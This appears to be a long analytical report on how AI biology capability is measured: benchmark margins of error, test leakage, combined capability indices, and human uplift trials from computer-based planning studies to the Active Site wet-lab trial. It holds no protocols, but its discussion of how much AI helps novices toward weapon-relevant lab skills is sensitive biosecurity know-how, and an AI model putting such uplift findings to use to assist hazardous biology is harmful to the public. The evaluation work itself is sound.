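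Models can answer the same question differently each time, so evaluators also repeat the whole test. SecureBio ran each knowledge test at least ten times and averaged the results. The margins in the GPT-5.5 table are so small that they can only reflect this variation between runs. If each is one standard error, a single run of the virology test typically landed about one point from the average. Averaging ten runs makes this source of error negligible.

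### Leaked questions

SecureBio puts canary strings in its tests. These unique pieces of text let people search for leaked copies and help developers keep the tests out of their training data. SecureBio also forbids companies to train on any part of its tests, withholds the solutions to its private tests, and reports only overall results so that a company cannot work out which questions its model got wrong.

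SecureBio also keeps a holdout set of questions that it shares with nobody outside, and regularly compares models' scores on it with their scores on the rest. A model that does much better on the shared questions may have seen them. However, a small holdout set can reveal only a large leak. If an evaluator held back 60 of 322 questions, scores on the two parts could easily differ by 14 points by chance. Comparing each model's gap with the gap for older models that could not have seen the questions would help show whether the holdout questions are simply harder.

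### How large a jump has to be

Even a test with no leaks and no refusals gives an uncertain score, because its questions are only a sample of those its author could have asked. The usual 95% margin of error for a score *p* on *n* questions is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For o3's score of 43.8% on the 322-question virology test, the margin is 5.4 points either way. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions, three for each of its 52 procedures, so a score of 40% has a margin of 7.7 points. With only one question per procedure, the margin would be 13.3 points, and a score of 40% would be compatible with a true skill of about 27% to 53%.

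SecureBio's margin of 0.3 points for GPT-5.5 on the virology test covers only how much the score would vary if the model took the same 322 questions again. The margin for a different set of virology questions of the same kind would be about 5.5 points. Judging a model's skill in virology requires the larger margin.

Companies often leave both figures out. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' model reports and found that only the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro gave labelled confidence intervals for the virology test. It also found that the reports for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 used an early variant of the test with slightly different questions, so their scores are not quite comparable with later ones.

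When an evaluator compares two models, both scores are uncertain, so the margin for the difference is larger, by a factor of about 1.4. The table below gives the margins for scores near 50%, where uncertainty is greatest, and assumes that each answer is simply right or wrong:

| Test | Questions | Margin for one score | Smallest clear difference between two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 | 5.5 points | 8 points |
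| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 7 points | 10 points |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 8 points | 11 points |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 10 points | 14 points |
| World Class Bio | 96 | 10 points | 14 points |

The last column is for readers who have only the two scores. An evaluator who has the individual answers can calculate a more accurate margin, because both models took the same questions and only those that exactly one model got right affect the difference. If there are *d* such questions, the margin is about 1.96 × √*d*/*n*. On the virology test, it is 4.7 points if *d* is 60 and 6.1 points if *d* is 100. GPT-5.5 scored 8.2 points more than o3, a clear improvement by either method.

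The improvement from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol is less certain. Without Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% on the virology test, a gain of about two points, or six or seven more correct answers. It scored about 60% on the molecular biology test, a gain of about four points, or about eight more correct answers. Ten repeated runs make it fairly certain that the newer model does better on these questions, but they don't show that it is better at virology in general. The gain of about nine points on World Class Bio would be clear only if the two models differed on no more than about 20 of the 96 questions.

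A series of models can show a trend even when each step is too small to distinguish from chance. If each of five successive models scores two points higher than the one before, the last is ten points above the starting point, which is more than chance would explain on the virology test. Evaluators should be slow to announce a jump from one release but take a steady rise over several releases seriously.

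### The first long series

Lennart Justen's *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks* (2025) was the first long series of biology scores. Justen tested 27 models, released between November 2022 and April 2025, on eight benchmarks, running each one ten times per model. On the text-only questions of the virology test, the best score rose more than fourfold over the period. He found that telling models to reason step by step made little difference, but the built-in reasoning modes of newer models usually improved their scores.

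The eight benchmarks have very different expert baselines, so Justen rescaled the scores with the formula (model − expert)/(1 − expert). A model that matches the experts gets 0, a perfect score gives 1, and a model below the experts gets a negative number. On the virology test, where experts averaged 22.1%, o3's 43.8% becomes (0.438 − 0.221)/(1 − 0.221), or 0.28, which means o3 covered 28% of the distance between the average virologist and a perfect score. GPT-5.5's 52.0% becomes 0.38.

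Rescaling puts the tests on one chart, but it makes progress toward expert level look steeper on tests with a high expert baseline. If experts score 80%, a model that scores zero gets −4, compared with −0.28 on the virology test. Results on high-baseline tests are also noisier. With a baseline of 80%, a four-point error in the model's score shifts the result by 0.2, compared with 0.05 on the virology test. An average of rescaled scores over several benchmarks would mostly reflect the tests with the highest baselines.

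*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) charts Justen's results for seven of the benchmarks together with scores from company reports. Models mostly scored below the experts in early 2023 and clearly above them by mid-2025. Ho and Berg also point out that companies seldom run their models on each other's private tests, so outsiders rarely know how the models compare on them. Tracking the trend over a long period needs one organisation that runs the same tests on every company's models.

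### The series since 2025

SecureBio began to publish such a series in June 2026, on a dashboard that covers more than three years, nine companies and over a dozen measures. Its own reports and TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page on a website that tracks dangerous AI capabilities, supply enough scores to extend the virology series:

| Model | Date | Virology Capabilities Test, all questions |
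|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 33.6% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (launch candidate) | June 2026 | About 54% |

Scores are still rising, but more slowly. They rose by about ten points in the six months to April 2025 and by about eight in the following year. The comparison is rough because it depends on which models mark the start and end of each period, and because the evaluators may not have used the same settings throughout. Refusals are unlikely to explain the slowdown, because GPT-5.5 did not refuse any of the questions.

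### Merging many tests into one index

Because easy and hard tests each show only part of the trend, SecureBio's dashboard also includes a Bio Capabilities Index, which combines several tests into one number. SecureBio says the index uses the same method as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into Epoch AI's general measure of model capability.

Epoch AI compares the method to chess ratings, which can be given to both players and puzzles. Each model has a number for its ability, and each benchmark has a number for its difficulty. Epoch AI gives the expected score as the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))), where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The expected score approaches 100% as ability rises above that level and 0% as it falls below.

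Suppose the slope is 1 and a new model raises the best ability from 1 to 3. The effect on three tests would be:

| | Difficulty 0 | Difficulty 2 | Difficulty 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability 1 | 73% | 27% | 2% |
| Ability 3 | 95% | 73% | 12% |
| Gain | 22 points | 46 points | 10 points |

The improvement in ability is the same in every column, but the gain in score is more than four times as large on the middle test as on the hardest one. A test is most sensitive to models whose ability is close to its difficulty. As *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, a test whose questions are all about equally hard is very sensitive within a narrow range. A test with a wide mix of difficulties covers a larger range, but its results are noisier because it has fewer questions at each level.

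A benchmark's slope also matters. Epoch AI gives the example of two general benchmarks with the same difficulty. On one, a model must gain about 13 points on Epoch's scale to raise its score from 20% to 80%, and on the other it must gain about 35. A 20-percentage-point rise in score therefore represents a much larger improvement in ability on the second benchmark.

The index can compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests. Suppose an old model scores 73% on an easy test and 27% on a hard one. With a slope of 1, the hard test is two units more difficult than the easy one. If a new model takes only the hard test and scores 73%, its ability is two units above the old model's, and it should score about 95% on the easy test. An evaluator can therefore drop the easy test from later runs and still place new models on the old scale.

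Epoch AI estimates every ability, difficulty and slope at once from all the available scores. It gives each model a single figure and a range of plausible values, and includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. The estimates don't use release dates, so any trend over time comes from the scores. Epoch AI sets the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a ten-point difference doesn't directly measure how much a model helps anyone.

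Merging biology tests can reduce the margin of error. SecureBio's four knowledge tests together have 718 questions. If those questions all measured the same skill, the margin for a score near 50% would be under four points, compared with ten for the pathogen test alone. Merging may also show a change of pace that a single test would miss. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's index, suggests using the method to detect sudden accelerations in capability.

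If several tests in an index measure nearly the same skill, that skill has more influence on the result than an evaluator may intend. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found this problem in AI safety benchmarks, where two popular tests ranked 192 models in very similar order. SecureBio's virology, molecular biology and pathogen tests share a format and an author, so an index that weights them heavily may partly measure how well models mark all the correct statements in a list. A test also stops contributing to an index when it no longer separates models. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that used the same family of methods, found that many biology tasks have reached this point and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult ones.

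Refusals can also lower a model's score on the index. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, an essay on how governments should prepare for dangerous biological capabilities in AI, the index is still rising clearly, but some newer models score below older ones from the same family because their safeguards refuse risky tasks. For example, a model of ability 1 should score 73% on a test of difficulty 0. If it refuses a third of the questions and the evaluator counts these as wrong, its score falls to 49% and its estimated ability falls to about 0, a loss half the size of the improvement in the example above. A falling index for one family of models may therefore reflect better safeguards rather than a loss of knowledge.

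The method also helps interpret the slowdown on the virology test. The logistic curve is steepest at 50%, so if ability had grown steadily, the score should have risen faster between 44% and 52% than between 34% and 44%, but it rose more slowly. Either models' skill at virology troubleshooting is now growing more slowly, or the highest achievable score is well below 100%, perhaps because some answers in the key are wrong. An index built from many tests is less sensitive to such a problem in any one of them.

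### Biology or general progress

Models have improved at almost everything since 2023, so a rising biology score may reflect only general improvement. Cai, a SecureBio researcher, said in December 2025 that trends in other fields seemed to match those in biology. In its essay, SecureBio makes a similar comparison with cybersecurity and expects biology to follow the same path.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because any two quantities that both rise over three years will be correlated. Models from 2024 score higher than models from 2023 on both biology and general benchmarks, even if the two skills have little to do with each other. Comparing models released at about the same time would give better evidence. If those with higher general scores also had higher biology scores, this would suggest that the two depend on the same underlying ability.

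Some results suggest that biology scores reflect something more specific than a single underlying ability. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the score on rare specialist knowledge rose by about nine points, while the virology score rose by about two. A single ability could produce unequal gains, but mainly if the tests differed in difficulty or slope, and both models scored between 50% and 70% on both tests. Company rankings also vary between tests. On LatchBio's test of agentic biology, which excludes refusals, the top three combinations of model and harness used Anthropic models and the bottom six used OpenAI models. On SecureBio's knowledge tests, OpenAI's models were at or near the top. The comparison is imperfect because the two organisations tested different sets of models, and OpenAI's smaller models may account for some of its low places.

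Statistical methods can address the question more directly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied their method to more than 5,000 questions from AI safety tests and found three separate abilities that together explained 77% of the variation between models. BenchMIRT, a tool from the AI research institute Ai2, estimates which abilities each question in a benchmark depends on. Evaluators could apply such a method to biology and general tests together to see whether biology appears as a separate ability or whether one general ability explains most of the scores.

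A simpler check is to plot each model's Bio Capabilities Index against its Epoch Capabilities Index and draw a line through the points. Most models will probably lie close to the line, so their biology scores will add little information beyond their general scores. A model well above the line is better at biology than its general ability would predict, perhaps because its developer trained it on biology data. A model well below it may have refused many questions, or its developer may have removed hazardous material from its training data.

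The answer also affects how much warning the trend can give. If biology scores mostly follow general ability, an evaluator can roughly predict a new model's biology score from its general scores and spend the limited time before release on models that depart from the prediction. General ability may also affect uplift directly. A model that better understands what a confused beginner means could help that person more in a laboratory, even if its biology scores stayed the same.

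## Checking scores against trials done on a computer

A rising trend in benchmark scores matters to an evaluator only if people can do more with the newer models. The quickest way to check this is a trial done entirely on a computer, though it leaves out hands-on laboratory work. Researchers can give novices the benchmark questions, let some of them use AI, and compare their answers with the models' answers. They can also ask people to write a plan for a complex biological project and have experts grade it.

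### Novices answering benchmark questions

Zhang and colleagues, at Scale AI (a company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers), SecureBio and two universities, tested two groups of novices on the benchmark questions themselves. Ten people, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered questions from six benchmarks over two months. The researchers switched each person between AI and internet-only from one task to the next, so they could compare each person's results under both conditions. Another 47 people, who had STEM backgrounds and could program in Python, worked on longer coding tasks. The researchers randomly assigned each person in this group to one condition, and most did a single task.

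Participants had an hour and a half for most questions and 13 hours for the longest task. Every 30 minutes, they entered their best guess and a confidence score. The AI group could use several models through one tool, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude Opus 4 was added halfway through. The group also had Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report.

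AI access raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This is an odds ratio, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as "4.16× more accurate". Their adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, a risk ratio of about 3.4. If accuracy without AI is 5%, the ends of the interval correspond to about 12% and 27% with AI. AI helped novices a lot by any of these measures, but they still got most questions wrong when using it.

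Results for individual benchmarks vary a lot. The table leaves out World Class Biology, a short-answer test on which the AI group also did better, and two other *ABC-Bench* tasks. A dash means the paper's text gives no number. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, and Long-Form Virology is a six-part design task.

| Benchmark | Questions or tasks used | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts | Models alone |
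|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 60 | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 40 | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 40 | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 28 | – | 42.2% | – | 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 18 | – | 27.8% | – | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best) |
| *ABC-Bench*, DNA design task | 1 | 16.7% | 77.8% | – | – |
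| Long-Form Virology | 1 | 58.2% | 53.4% | – | – |

The AI group beat the internet-only group on seven of the eight benchmarks. It also beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert score, while the experts did better on the molecular biology test. On the virology test, novices with AI did better than the average virologist working in their own speciality. The novices had more time per question, so the result does not show that they would match a virologist given the same time.

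### The gap between a model and its user

Novices with AI usually scored lower than the best model did alone. They scored 25.3% on the molecular biology test, compared with the model's 49.2%, and 42.2% on LAB-Bench, compared with 60.5%. On the virology test, AI raised novices' scores from 5.1% to 27.7%. The nearest comparison is o3's 43.8%, from SecureBio's own run on the full set of questions, so AI closed roughly 58% of the gap between the novices' unaided score and o3's. On the pathogen test, novices with AI reached the average model's score.

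Humanity's Last Exam is the only question-and-answer benchmark on which the novices clearly beat the average model. They also beat the best model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model helps most on open-ended questions, but the evidence for this is thin. The novices' score of 27.8% matches five right answers out of 18, which would make a single answer worth more than five points, and the best model was less than seven points behind. A few participants had also found questions from this exam posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

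A model's own score on a test was therefore a poor guide to how well novices would do on it with the model's help. The best model scored more than twice as high on the molecular biology test as on Humanity's Last Exam, but novices with AI did slightly worse on the molecular biology test. An evaluator tracking new models also needs to know whether novices do better on the same test when the model improves. The study cannot show this because participants chose freely among several models. Only 11% of them used Claude Opus 4, the newest, and the researchers found that it had no significant effect on the results. Even a significant effect could have come from differences in skill or effort between the people who picked the newest model and the others.

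### Why people get less from a model than it knows

In a benchmark run, the model receives the whole question and an instruction to mark every correct statement. Novices often asked something else. About 80% of the AI group asked a model for a direct answer at some point, but many also split the problem into smaller questions or asked for background. One participant complained that a model had looked for the best-fitting options instead of all the correct ones. On SecureBio's tests, one wrong mark makes the whole answer wrong. If the novices had changed a single statement in half of the best model's correct answers on the molecular biology test, and had corrected none of its wrong ones, the score would have dropped from about 49% to about 25%, which is almost exactly what the novices scored.

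Checking the models' answers did not necessarily help. In the AI group, 83% of participants tried to verify the answers, and 52% expressed doubt about which of several models to believe. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Checking works only if the checker can tell a right answer from a wrong one. A novice who overrules a model that is right half the time will often replace a good answer with a bad one.

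The participants were also poor judges of their own answers. When they said they were 100% confident, those with AI were right about 45% of the time and those with only the internet about 35%. Participants could stop early if they thought they had made no progress since the last checkpoint, so some may have stopped too soon because of misplaced confidence.

Some of the gap comes from the study's setup rather than from how people used the models. On most benchmarks, participants are compared with the best single model, but they did not know which model that was. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model they used most, received only a third of their messages. Someone who had read the published benchmark scores could have chosen better. Participants were also paid by the hour with no bonus for correct answers, and someone with a strong motive would probably have worked harder. The AI group's scores on most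 tests rose as the hours passed, while the internet-only group's scores barely changed.

Scale AI's *LLM novice uplift*, the company's own summary of the study, concludes that a model's capability alone does not determine the risk. That is right, but the size of the gap on these tests is probably a poor guide to its size in a real project. Anyone can close most of the gap on a benchmark by pasting the full question into the best model and copying the answer, but a real project has no ready-made question to paste. As people learn to trust the models, the gap could therefore shrink quickly on benchmarks and remain large in practice.

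### How far to trust the study

The results for six of the eight benchmarks come from ten people. Each person answered many questions, but answers from the same person are not independent, and another ten people might have used the models differently. The coding tasks had about 15 participants each, or seven or eight per group, so the jump from 16.7% to 77.8% on the DNA design task depends on very few people. On another *ABC-Bench* task, both groups scored zero.

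Participants knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. The researchers logged every use of their own tool but could not rule out that someone in the internet-only condition used a chatbot elsewhere, which would make the measured uplift too small. Participants' lack of experience was self-reported, and one of them, working without AI on a LAB-Bench question, wrote about drawing on past laboratory work.

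Long-Form Virology was the only benchmark without a gain. The researchers gave the human participants the published paper on which the task was based and two hours to read it. They suspect this removed the part of the work where AI helps most, which is finding and digesting the right source. With so few participants, the result could also be due to chance. The instructions for human participants also left out a section worth three of the ten grading points in the last part, so the researchers graded people on the remaining seven. The models took the task alone and without the paper. Two of the four refused most or all of the prompts, and refusals counted as zero, so the model average reflects refusals as well as ability.

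The finding on safeguards is weaker than it sounds. According to the abstract, 89.6% of participants with AI "reported little difficulty" getting dual-use information, but this figure includes everyone whose notes did not mention such difficulty. The labels are also evidently noisy, because the language model that labelled the notes recorded AI refusals for 22% of the internet-only participants, who were not supposed to be using AI. Still, the AI group's scores show that refusals did not stop the participants from getting useful help.

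Even a perfect version of this study would measure only work done on a computer. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary that compares the study with the Active Site trial, concludes that the cognitive obstacles to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones.

### The planning trials of 2024

Planning trials are closer to a real project because participants are not given questions and have to work out for themselves what they need to know. They receive a goal in a hypothetical scenario and write a plan, which biosecurity experts grade. The drawback is that the scores depend on the graders' judgement instead of an answer key.

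RAND published one of the first such trials in 2024, with 36 people whose experience ranged from none to expert. Some had only the internet, and others also had one of two publicly available language models. People with one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only group, people with the other scored slightly higher, and neither difference was statistically significant. The models' refusals hindered the participants who used them.

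OpenAI reported a larger trial in January 2024, with 50 PhD-level experts and 50 students. It gave the AI groups a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards, which avoided some of the trouble RAND had with refusals. On a ten-point scale, AI access raised the experts' scores by 0.88 points for accuracy and 0.82 for completeness. The students' scores rose by 0.25 and 0.41. None of these gains was statistically significant.

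The weak results fit the benchmark scores of the time, since GPT-4 was well behind the models that later beat virologists. But a small trial would also find weak results if the models helped a moderate amount. If OpenAI split each set of 50 evenly, it had 25 people per group, and a trial with groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. The two trials rule out a very large effect from early models, but not a smaller one.

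### Anthropic's trials

Anthropic has run planning trials on several of its models. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a trial for Anthropic but none for the other six AI companies it covered. One of those six was OpenAI, whose GPT-4 trial was by then 18 months old.

For the trial in its May 2025 system card (the document a company publishes about a new model's abilities and risks), Anthropic contracted participants through two outside firms and divided them into groups of 8 to 10. They had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. The internet-only group averaged 25%, compared with 42% for people with Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% for people with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic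 reports these as uplifts of 1.70 and 2.53 times. Every plan contained at least one critical failure.

Anthropic gives each average a margin of 11 to 13 points either way. If those margins are standard deviations, which show how much individuals differed, both models clearly helped. If they are standard errors, which show the uncertainty of the average, the result for Opus 4 is only just significant and the result for Sonnet 4 could easily be due to chance.

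The control group's score limits how large an uplift ratio can be. With an internet-only score of 25%, the largest possible ratio is 4 and the largest possible gain is 75 percentage points, unless the rubric allows scores above 100%. Anthropic had set a ratio of 5, or a gain of 80 percentage points, as the level that would indicate significant additional risk, so neither could be reached with this control group. A weaker control group would have produced a higher ratio for the same model, so a ratio should always be reported with the two scores used to calculate it.

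In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic presents the trial alongside a chart of Claude's rising scores on the Virology Capabilities Test. It calls text-based trials "imperfect proxies" for real scenarios, but argues that they make AI help for a non-expert attacker plausible. The two results do point the same way for Opus 4, which has the highest score on both. For the other models the match depends on the test. The table shows how three of Anthropic's models did on the trial and on other tests in the same system card:

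| Measure | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, ratio to internet-only group | 1.53 | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| Long virology task 1 | Lowest | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Long virology task 2 | Lowest | 0.635 | 0.720 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Middle | Lowest | Highest |
| Weapons-related knowledge questions answered better than experts (of 33) | 18 | 17 | 17 |
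| Questions on unusual biology | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.45 |

The long virology tasks, in which a model must complete a process with many steps, rank the models in the same order as the trial. So do three of the four parts of LAB-Bench that Anthropic uses. The Virology Capabilities Test puts Sonnet 4 below Sonnet 3.7, the reverse of the trial, and the knowledge questions hardly distinguish the models at all. A long task is plausibly a better stand-in for writing a long plan than a set of separate questions. But three models can be ranked in only six ways, so a test that ranked them at random would have a one in six chance of matching the trial. The difference in uplift between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 is also small enough to be noise, in which case the Virology Capabilities Test's ranking would not be an error.

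### Why the trials do not yet form a series

Benchmark scores kept rising, but later trials did not settle whether those scores track trial results. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 48% on the Virology Capabilities Test. In Anthropic's trial of that model, PhD-level participants did 1.97 times as well on a virology task with AI as with the internet alone. Anthropic reported a trial of Claude Mythos Preview with 33 PhD-level biologists in 2026. Those with AI scored 0.64, against 0.37 for the internet-only group, a ratio of 1.73. The difference was statistically significant, though graders judged none of the plans fully viable.

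The uplift ratio fell from 2.53 to 1.97 to 1.73 while benchmark scores rose, but it is almost certainly wrong to conclude that better models help less. Anthropic had moved from testing help for non-experts to testing help for trained biologists, who do better without AI and so have less to gain. With a control score of 37%, the ratio cannot go above 2.7. The tasks changed too. The gain in percentage points also fell, from 38 to 27, and it is impossible to tell how much of that fall comes from the participants, the tasks or the models.

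Grading can also change between rounds. When Deloitte updated its rubric, Anthropic had the older Sonnet 3.7 trial re-marked, which produced the ratio of 1.53 in the table. Re-marking puts old and new plans on the same scale, but it cannot correct for differences between the people who wrote them.

A company could fix most of this by including an older model in every new trial. One group would have the internet, one last year's model and one the new model, so changes in recruitment or grading between trials would not affect the difference between the two AI groups. Evaluators would also have two models with a benchmark score and an uplift result from the same trial, which benchmark tracking needs.

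Such trials would have to be bigger than Anthropic's 2025 trials. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 13 points, a trial with nine people per group can reliably detect a difference of about 18 points between models. That was enough to distinguish Opus 4 from Sonnet 4, which were 21 points apart, but successive models may differ by less. Detecting a ten-point difference takes nearly 30 people per group, or about 85 across three groups. At the $50 an hour that Scale AI paid its coding participants, two eight-hour days for 85 people would cost $68,000 in wages. Recruitment and expert grading would add to that, but the total would probably still be a small fraction of the $1.9 million cost of the Active Site trial.

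## Checking scores against trials in a laboratory

Neither benchmark questions nor written plans involve laboratory work. The Active Site trial, which ran from June to August 2025, tested 153 novices on that work. It is also a fairly direct test of benchmark scores, because the researchers used those scores to choose the AI models.

### The models and the tasks

Hong and colleagues picked the three companies whose models did best on the Virology Capabilities Test, ProtocolQA and CloningScenarios, using results Justen had published about five weeks before the first session. The models ran without the filters that normally block hazardous requests, so refusals probably interfered less than in RAND's planning trial.

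Most participants were undergraduates. Half came from biology-related fields, but 84% scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of biology experience. They received the goal of each task and a list of available materials, some of them irrelevant, and could try each task as often as they liked.

The warm-up task, micropipetting, tests precise hand work. Cell culture means keeping cells healthy and uncontaminated over several generations, which people usually learn beside a mentor. In molecular cloning, the participant plans at a computer which pieces of DNA to join, then continues at the bench. Virus production, which used a harmless virus, is long work with living cells. The final task, RNA quantification, tests measurement and data analysis. The researchers called cell culture, cloning and virus production the core tasks, and their main measure was the share of people who completed all three.

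### Completion and progress

Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
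| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, although cell culture comes close (P = 0.059, on a one-sided test of whether the AI group did better). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in cell culture was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and significant (P = 0.025). However, the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks. Even if AI made no difference to any of the four tasks after the warm-up, the chance that at least one would pass the usual significance threshold would be nearly one in five. Other results also favour a real effect on cell culture. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average, and its median successful participant needed three attempts instead of four.

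Because so few people finished the core tasks, the researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in a single statistical model that accounts for differences in task difficulty and individual skill. They decided on this analysis after the trial. The model estimates that AI access multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. It gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. For the core tasks as a whole, the model's estimate is 1.32, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. Active Site's own summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, quotes the second range, so readers may see either range described as the result.

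The AI group also got further through the work. The researchers divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group completed each step except the last one in cloning. (Active Site's summary counts 16 of 17 steps, with the same exception.) This evidence is weaker than it looks, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so an early lead in a task tends to carry through. Some early steps also required very little. In cloning, for example, participants completed one step by requesting materials, even the wrong ones. The AI group made its first request sooner but asked for the correct materials at about the same rate as the internet group.

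### What informed people expected

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran before the results were in. It asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group would complete the core tasks. Their median forecasts are a rough record of how well-informed people interpreted the evidence of mid-2025, including the benchmark scores:

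| | Internet only | With AI | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 points |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. The forecasters overestimated how much AI would help and underestimated how hard the work is for a novice with or without AI. The virologists were furthest off on difficulty, expecting more than four times as many people in the internet group to finish as did. But they came closer than the superforecasters to the pooled estimate of AI's effect. They expected AI to multiply the success rate by only about 1.3, while the superforecasters expected it to double. The groups were small, and Parry and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any one group and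 the rest.

The survey also asked about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, now knowing the trial's result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters evidently considered the trial relevant but not decisive. They also estimated the risk if a future trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and their median rose to 0.7%.

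The median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated with newer models in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. In a group of 77 people, 7% is five or six successes. Active Site observed four, so a repeat of the same size could not confirm such a small change.

### Low statistical power

Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if that effect is real. Hong and colleagues had planned for 90% power, but far fewer people finished the core tasks than they had expected. Based on the success rate they saw in the internet group, they calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3. An odds ratio of 2 would mean that AI raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and the trial would have missed an effect of that size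 about two times in three.

Because so few people finished, a reliable test for that effect would need about 440 people per group, almost six times as many as took part. If half of the internet group had finished, about 145 per group would have been enough to detect the same odds ratio.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, none of whom had laboratory experience. Five could use the internet, and the other five could use both the internet and OpenAI's o1 model. They attempted a three-day exercise in routine work with bacteria and could try again if they failed. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five without. After the second attempt, the totals were four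 with AI and three without. A final laboratory check confirmed the right product for three people with AI and two without.

If AI had made no difference, chance alone would produce a first-attempt gap at least that large about one time in four. Staff also helped participants who were stuck, which probably raised the results of both groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues say that the task was too easy to show uplift well, and recommend tasks that few people, or none, can complete without AI. Such tasks are good for detecting a very large effect, but they can work poorly for a modest one, as they did for Active Site, because a trial with almost no successes has little to compare. Tasks that around half of the internet group can complete are better for measuring the size of an effect.

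Low statistical power cannot explain the whole gap between benchmark and laboratory results, though. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices who answered benchmark questions with models of about the same generation had 4.16 times the odds of success of novices without AI, with a lower limit of 2.63. In the Active Site trial, the highest odds ratio across the five tasks was 1.8, for cell culture. These estimates are uncertain, but a benefit as large as the one on benchmark questions would probably have shown up on at least some of the tasks.

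### Tacit knowledge and bad advice

The usual explanation for the gap is that laboratory skill is tacit. Participants' opinions partly support this, since both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show how a healthy culture looks or how to hold an instrument, which a written answer conveys poorly.

The results for individual tasks fit this explanation less well. When planning the trial, the researchers used pilot work to estimate success rates for the core tasks:

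| Core task | Planning assumption, internet only → with AI | Observed, internet only → with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% → 58% | 55% → 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% → 85.5% | 18% → 16% |
| Virus production | 42% → 63% | 12% → 18% |

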